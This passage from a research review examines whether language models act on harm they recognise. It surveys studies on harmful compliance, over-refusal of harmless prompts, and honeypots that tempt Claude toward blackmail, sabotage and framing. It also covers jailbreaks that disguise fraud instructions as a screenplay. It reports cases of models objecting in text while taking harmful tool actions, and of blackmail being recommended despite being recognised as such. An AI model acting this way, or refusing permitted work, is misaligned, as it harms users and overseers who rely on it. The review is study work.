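| Separates new pairs better | No change | A better judgment that the model doesn't act on |

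The results of Safety Reasoning with Guidelines suggest that the second row is the most likely, because its training examples described no disguises but still helped against disguised attacks. A student might also classify the request only once it begins to reason, and the improvement would then first appear at the end of the trace.

The tester would then remove the harm direction while the student processed the fraud-manual request. If the student stopped refusing and no longer mentioned fraud, its decision and its explanation would both depend on that signal. If it still refused and still produced the explanation that the film was a cover for fraud, the prompt must affect the explanation through at least one other route, and the tester would first check the cues in the screenplay. Adding the direction while the student processed the fraudster-scene request would test whether the signal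 causes a refusal and an explanation that mentions fraud. Training the copies would take little compute, so most of the effort would go into writing the pairs.

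## Acting on what is understood

A model could meet the working definition of threat understanding and still help with the threat, just as a con artist understands the fraud he commits. Whether explanation training makes a model safer therefore also depends on whether the reasons it has learned affect what it does.

A model knows a reason if it can state the reason or apply it to a case when asked. It has internalised the reason if it acts on it without being prompted and changes its conduct when the reason no longer applies. A student that refuses all crime fiction will refuse the fraud-manual request without a reminder. But it will also refuse the fraudster-scene request, so it can't be acting on the reason that the monologue would teach a working fraud.

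People can fail to act on what they know without being con artists. A learner driver may know why she should check her mirrors, and do so whenever her instructor mentions it, yet forget in busy traffic. A reminder helps her but would not change how a con artist behaves, so it is useful to see how a model's behaviour changes when a tester reminds it of what it knows.

### Recognising harm and helping anyway

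*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models three tests based on the same 328 cases. In each case, an AI agent (a model that acts by using software tools) had done something risky, such as deleting files without checking whether they mattered. The models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time when they read a short description of the action, and 78.2% of the time when they read the full record of what the agent did. When they had to continue from the point just before the risky action, they acted safely only 13.3% of the time.

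These figures probably exaggerate the gap. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored perfectly on both recognition tests. The researchers also chose cases in which agents had already gone wrong, and the models date from 2023 to early 2025. The effect of reminders is more informative. Adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of safe conduct from 18.3% to 55.2%. When the same model instead reviewed each proposed action using an abstract description of the situation, the rate was 79.6%. The model evidently had knowledge that it could use but didn't use on its own.

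*R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar diagnosis for harmful requests. The study asked DeepSeek reasoning models whether each of 100 prompts was harmful, and they could tell about as well as ordinary chat models. It concluded that reasoning models have enough safety knowledge but fail to activate it while they reason. Telling the models to decide whether each request was harmful before responding reduced compliance with harmful requests from 80.2% to 54.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 82.7% to 51.0% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

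That is a large effect for one instruction, but both models still complied more than half the time. The compliance rate doesn't show how many of those requests they judged harmless and how many they judged harmful but fulfilled anyway.

R1-ACT builds the reminder into training. Each trace restates the request, gives a one-sentence judgment of whether it is harmful, and then either stops or works out an answer. The full training set has 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The table compares it with simpler versions, giving the 7-billion-parameter model before the 8-billion-parameter one.

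| Training | Complies with harmful requests | Answers harmless XSTest prompts | Average on mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2%, 79.4% | 99.6%, 99.6% | 72.6%, 58.1% |
| Refusals only | 3.3%, 2.1% | 54.8%, 65.2% | 55.8%, 54.1% |
| Three-step traces, harmful requests only | 4.1%, 7.8% | 22.4%, 25.2% | 69.8%, 58.7% |
| Three-step traces, with harmless requests | 17.1%, 9.8% | 69.6%, 88.0% | 69.5%, 59.8% |

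These results don't fit the diagnosis very well. Bare refusals, which activate no judgment of harm, reduced harmful compliance more than the traces did. When all the training requests were harmful, adding the judgment step made the models refuse far more harmless prompts, which looks like a habit of calling things harmful. The 100 harmless examples reversed much of this effect, but the full method's implied *d′* is still only about 1.5 for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger, compared with 2.0 and 2.4 for refusals alone. These values are rough because the harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections. The traces' clearest benefit was preserving the models' ability in mathematics and coding. A fairer comparison would give the refusal-only models the same 100 harmless examples.

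The trained model misjudged the requests in the failures that In and colleagues print. It judged a dangerous home-chemistry request harmless when the user presented it as educational, and judged a question about how to "kill" a computer process potentially harmful. It acted on both judgments, so neither failure was one of activation.

### Four outcomes

A tester has to measure understanding and refusal on the same requests to tell whether a model misjudged a request or ignored its own correct judgment. Han, Jeon and colleagues did this in *Safety for Whom?* (October 2026), using a benchmark of 2,902 harmful requests to an assistant that sees what the user sees, as it might through smart glasses. They asked each model separately what the user wanted to do and what harm could follow. They counted a model as understanding a request if it identified the action and explained well enough who would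 be harmed, how, and with what result. They counted any response that withheld usable help as a refusal.

This gives four possible outcomes. The table shows how often each occurred for four of the nine models.

| Model | Understood and refused ("ideal guard") | Understood but answered ("alignment gap") | Refused without understanding ("reflexive refusal") | Answered without understanding ("comprehension gap") |
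|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.9% | 9.9% | 11.2% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 35.1% | 35.6% | 7.2% | 22.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 30.0% | 17.7% | 15.6% | 36.7% |
| Baichuan 1.5 | 7.1% | 12.8% | 26.7% | 53.4% |

Gemini understood 70.7% of the requests and answered half of those. When one user wanted to record another person secretly, Gemini correctly identified the harm to that person's privacy, yet suggested places to hide the camera. It may have recognised the harm and helped anyway. But the questions about harm were separate from the request for help, so it may instead have failed to recall the harm when it gave the advice.

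The models were more likely to refuse requests they understood. Across all nine, the refusal rate was 50.2% for those requests and 24.4% for the rest. Every model showed this difference, although Baichuan's was tiny (about 36% compared with 33%).

Some of the alignment gap may reflect a policy of leaving personal risks to the user, rather than a lapse. Models were worst at recognising harm when the user was the one at risk, and Han and colleagues suggest that models may treat such risks as a personal choice. A model that does recognise the risk might help for the same reason, which could be defensible in mild cases. The benchmark also has no harmless requests, so a model could do well on refusals just by refusing readily.

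The four outcomes also put a limit on what internalising reasons can achieve. If *U* means that the model understands the harm, then

*P*(refuse) = *P*(*U*) *P*(refuse | *U*) + *P*(not *U*) *P*(refuse | not *U*)

If training made each model refuse everything it understood and changed nothing else, Gemini's refusal rate would rise from 42% to 78%. Baichuan's would rise only from 34% to 47%, because it doesn't recognise most of the harm.

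How often models act on what they recognise also varies by subject. According to *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), openly available models identified the harm but gave guidance anyway in 4% of cases about trafficking and 79% of cases about surveillance. Surveillance has more legitimate uses, which may explain part of the difference, but the difference also suggests that models learn restraint subject by subject rather than from a general reason against causing harm.

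Stating an objection doesn't guarantee restraint either. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call. In 8.57% of them, the model took a harmful action while refusing or raising an ethical objection in its text. Llama 4 Scout did this in about half of its cases. An explanation-trained student that acts through tools could likewise explain a fraud well while carrying it out, and a tester who read only the text would count that as a refusal.

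These gaps aren't inevitable. In *GrandGuard* (2026), which concerns risks to older people, most models did much worse at responding safely than at flagging unsafe prompts, but the Claude Sonnet models did well at both.

### Training on reasons for good conduct

The best evidence that teaching reasons can change conduct comes from research on misconduct by AI agents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in honeypots, staged scenarios that tempt a model to reach its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI resisted. This helped only modestly, while training on responses that also discussed the ethics of the choice helped far more.

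The model that wrote the better responses had extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to oppose deception, which were removed before training. In responses written without these instructions, the AI often carried on with its task and ignored the temptation. Those examples showed good conduct without showing that there was a choice to make, which may be why they taught so little. However, the instructions also promoted particular values, including honesty and deference to human decisions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. The amount of data doesn't explain the result, because cutting every set to 8,000 examples made little difference.

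A second dataset, in which Claude advises users facing ethical dilemmas, gave more impressive results. The AI itself faces no temptation in these examples. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct in the honeypots to around 1%, about the same as training on roughly 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the honeypots. The advice-trained model also did best on a broader assessment of misconduct. Training on advice would have helped little if the model had merely learned to spot honeypots, so this is good evidence that something more general carried over from what the model tells others to do to what it does itself.

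The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, training reduced misconduct only from 22% to 19%, even though the original responses had also been written under instructions to follow the constitution. This suggests that advice needs to do more than sound thoughtful, but rewriting may have changed the recommendations as well as the reasons for them, so it isn't certain that better reasons made the difference.

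The researchers acknowledge that they tested the methods in a limited set of situations and don't fully understand why they work. They also caution that other developers might get different results with other models, and they don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewards cheating.

### Reasons that come before the examples

Demonstrations can leave open which reason a model should learn from them, just as several rules fitted the same prompts in the toy example of refusal training. *Model Spec Midtraining* tries to settle this before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues train a model on documents that discuss how it should behave and why, after its original training on text, and then fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour. In the cheese experiment described earlier, this led one model to learn to value affordability and another to learn loyalty to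 American culture from identical fine-tuning.

The method also reduced the rate of misconduct by agents, from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on examples with reasoning traces, as in the first stage of deliberative alignment, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%. But with enough of those examples, the second model did about as well without the documents.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated both experiments independently. They point out that documents praising affordability could make a model favour cheap things without changing what it learns from the cheese examples. Let *T*(*m*, *a*) be how strongly a model shows a value, where *m* is 1 if it read the documents and *a* is 1 if it trained on the cheese examples. If the documents change what the examples teach, then

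*T*(1, 1) − *T*(0, 1) − *T*(1, 0) + *T*(0, 0) > 0

The effect was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases tested (two values in each of six models) and marginal in one. In the Llama model, it appeared for American values but not for affordability. So the documents can change how a model generalises, but not reliably.

The result on misconduct held up better. One Qwen model misbehaved 6% of the time when trained on the documents and 44% without them. But when 2% of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the documents, the rates rose to 31% with the documents and 65% without them. When 20% of the examples did, the model trained on the documents misbehaved 67% of the time, as often as a model with neither kind of training.

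Another of their experiments clearly separates knowing from internalising. Models read documents about a fictional shipping business in which AI dispatchers follow a charter. They then trained on 8,192 decisions in which the crew favoured by the charter was always the cheapest. When the charter and price later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing just 164 of the training decisions to favour price over the charter cut this to 13%. Yet in conversation the model could still recall the charter, and was about as likely as before to say it preferred following rules to making a profit.

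In a version that used reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. The charter is mostly a list of procedures, so the experiment may underestimate how much fuller reasons could help. It still shows that endorsing a rule in conversation is weak evidence that a model will follow it.

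Developers have seen the same gap in their own models. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that early versions of Gemini 3 Flash, trained on documents about good traits, could list those traits before they reliably showed them. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a model was trained on fictional accounts of AIs that chose well and explained why. The benefit largely disappeared on realistic tests after the model was trained to reason. Accounts of AIs that chose badly sometimes helped as much or more. This may be because any discussion of the subject made misconduct more salient, in which case the benefit did not come from the reasons in the documents.

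### Reasons, character or style

Claude's conduct may instead have improved because it learned to play a better character or adopt a more careful style of deliberation, without being guided by the reasons themselves.

Considerable evidence supports the role of character. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, although the reasons against sabotage are the same whatever the AI is called. Stories about admirable AIs also reduced misconduct, even though they weren't about blackmail or the other temptations in the tests. After training on documents about the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the models had not fully adopted Claude's character.

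They also worried that a model might memorise the constitution without internalising it. They were partly reassured because models that recalled it better also did better on open-ended questions and in the blackmail test. But those models were trained on different amounts of text, and more training text could improve recall and behaviour separately.

A character need not be superficial. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) finds that adopting a persona mostly leaves a model's internal representations of truth unchanged, but deeper character training begins to shift them. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes character in terms of stable values, which lead to predictable responses to related reasons over time. On that view, learning an honest character partly means coming to be guided by reasons for honesty, so the two explanations overlap.

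They still make different predictions in some cases. A model guided by the reason against blackmail should behave equally well under any name. It should also send an executive an unwelcome but legitimate message, because the reason doesn't apply to it. The honeypots contain only temptations, so a model that had become too cautious to send any such message would do just as well on them. A safety test that uses only attacks has the same weakness.

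Models certainly pick up style, but it is less likely to be the whole explanation. When Google DeepMind's researchers trained a model on examples of asking for clarification, it began to do so even for "What is 1+1?". But when they removed examples that opened by validating the user's feelings, the retrained model used such openings less often and was still about as good at not confirming users' delusions, so the better conduct evidently didn't depend on that habit. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, explanations of values also prevented the misuse of rules better than subrules of equal length did, which is hard to attribute to length or thoroughness alone. The content of the reasons therefore probably affects conduct, but partly by shaping a character, and a little contrary training can weaken the effect.

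### Why this may not help against deceptive users

An AI considering blackmail usually has the relevant facts. In one example from *Teaching Claude Why*, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that using a man's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", then recommended it anyway. The model already recognised what it was doing, so training only had to teach it to let that recognition guide what it did.

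A jailbreak hides the relevant facts, so a model firmly committed to never assisting fraud would still write the fraud-manual monologue if it took the request for an ordinary film scene. In terms of the four outcomes, stronger reasons can close the alignment gap but do not directly affect the comprehension gap. They might even make a model suspicious enough to refuse screenwriters as well.

The advice data includes users who are tempted to break rules or evade oversight, but they describe their situations openly. Kutasov and colleagues think it sensible to train directly against a specific jailbreak, because that is a narrow fault, whereas they see blackmail as a symptom of a much broader one.

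Training on ethical advice could still make a model somewhat better at recognising deception. A model that habitually considers consequences might work out what the monologue would enable someone to do, and so find the fraud instructions. SInternal's training in criticising answers made models more resistant to disguised attacks. To find out whether ethical advice has a similar effect, a tester could measure *d′* on new matched pairs before and after the advice training. A clear rise would suggest that learning reasons for good conduct had also improved the model's ability to recognise deception.
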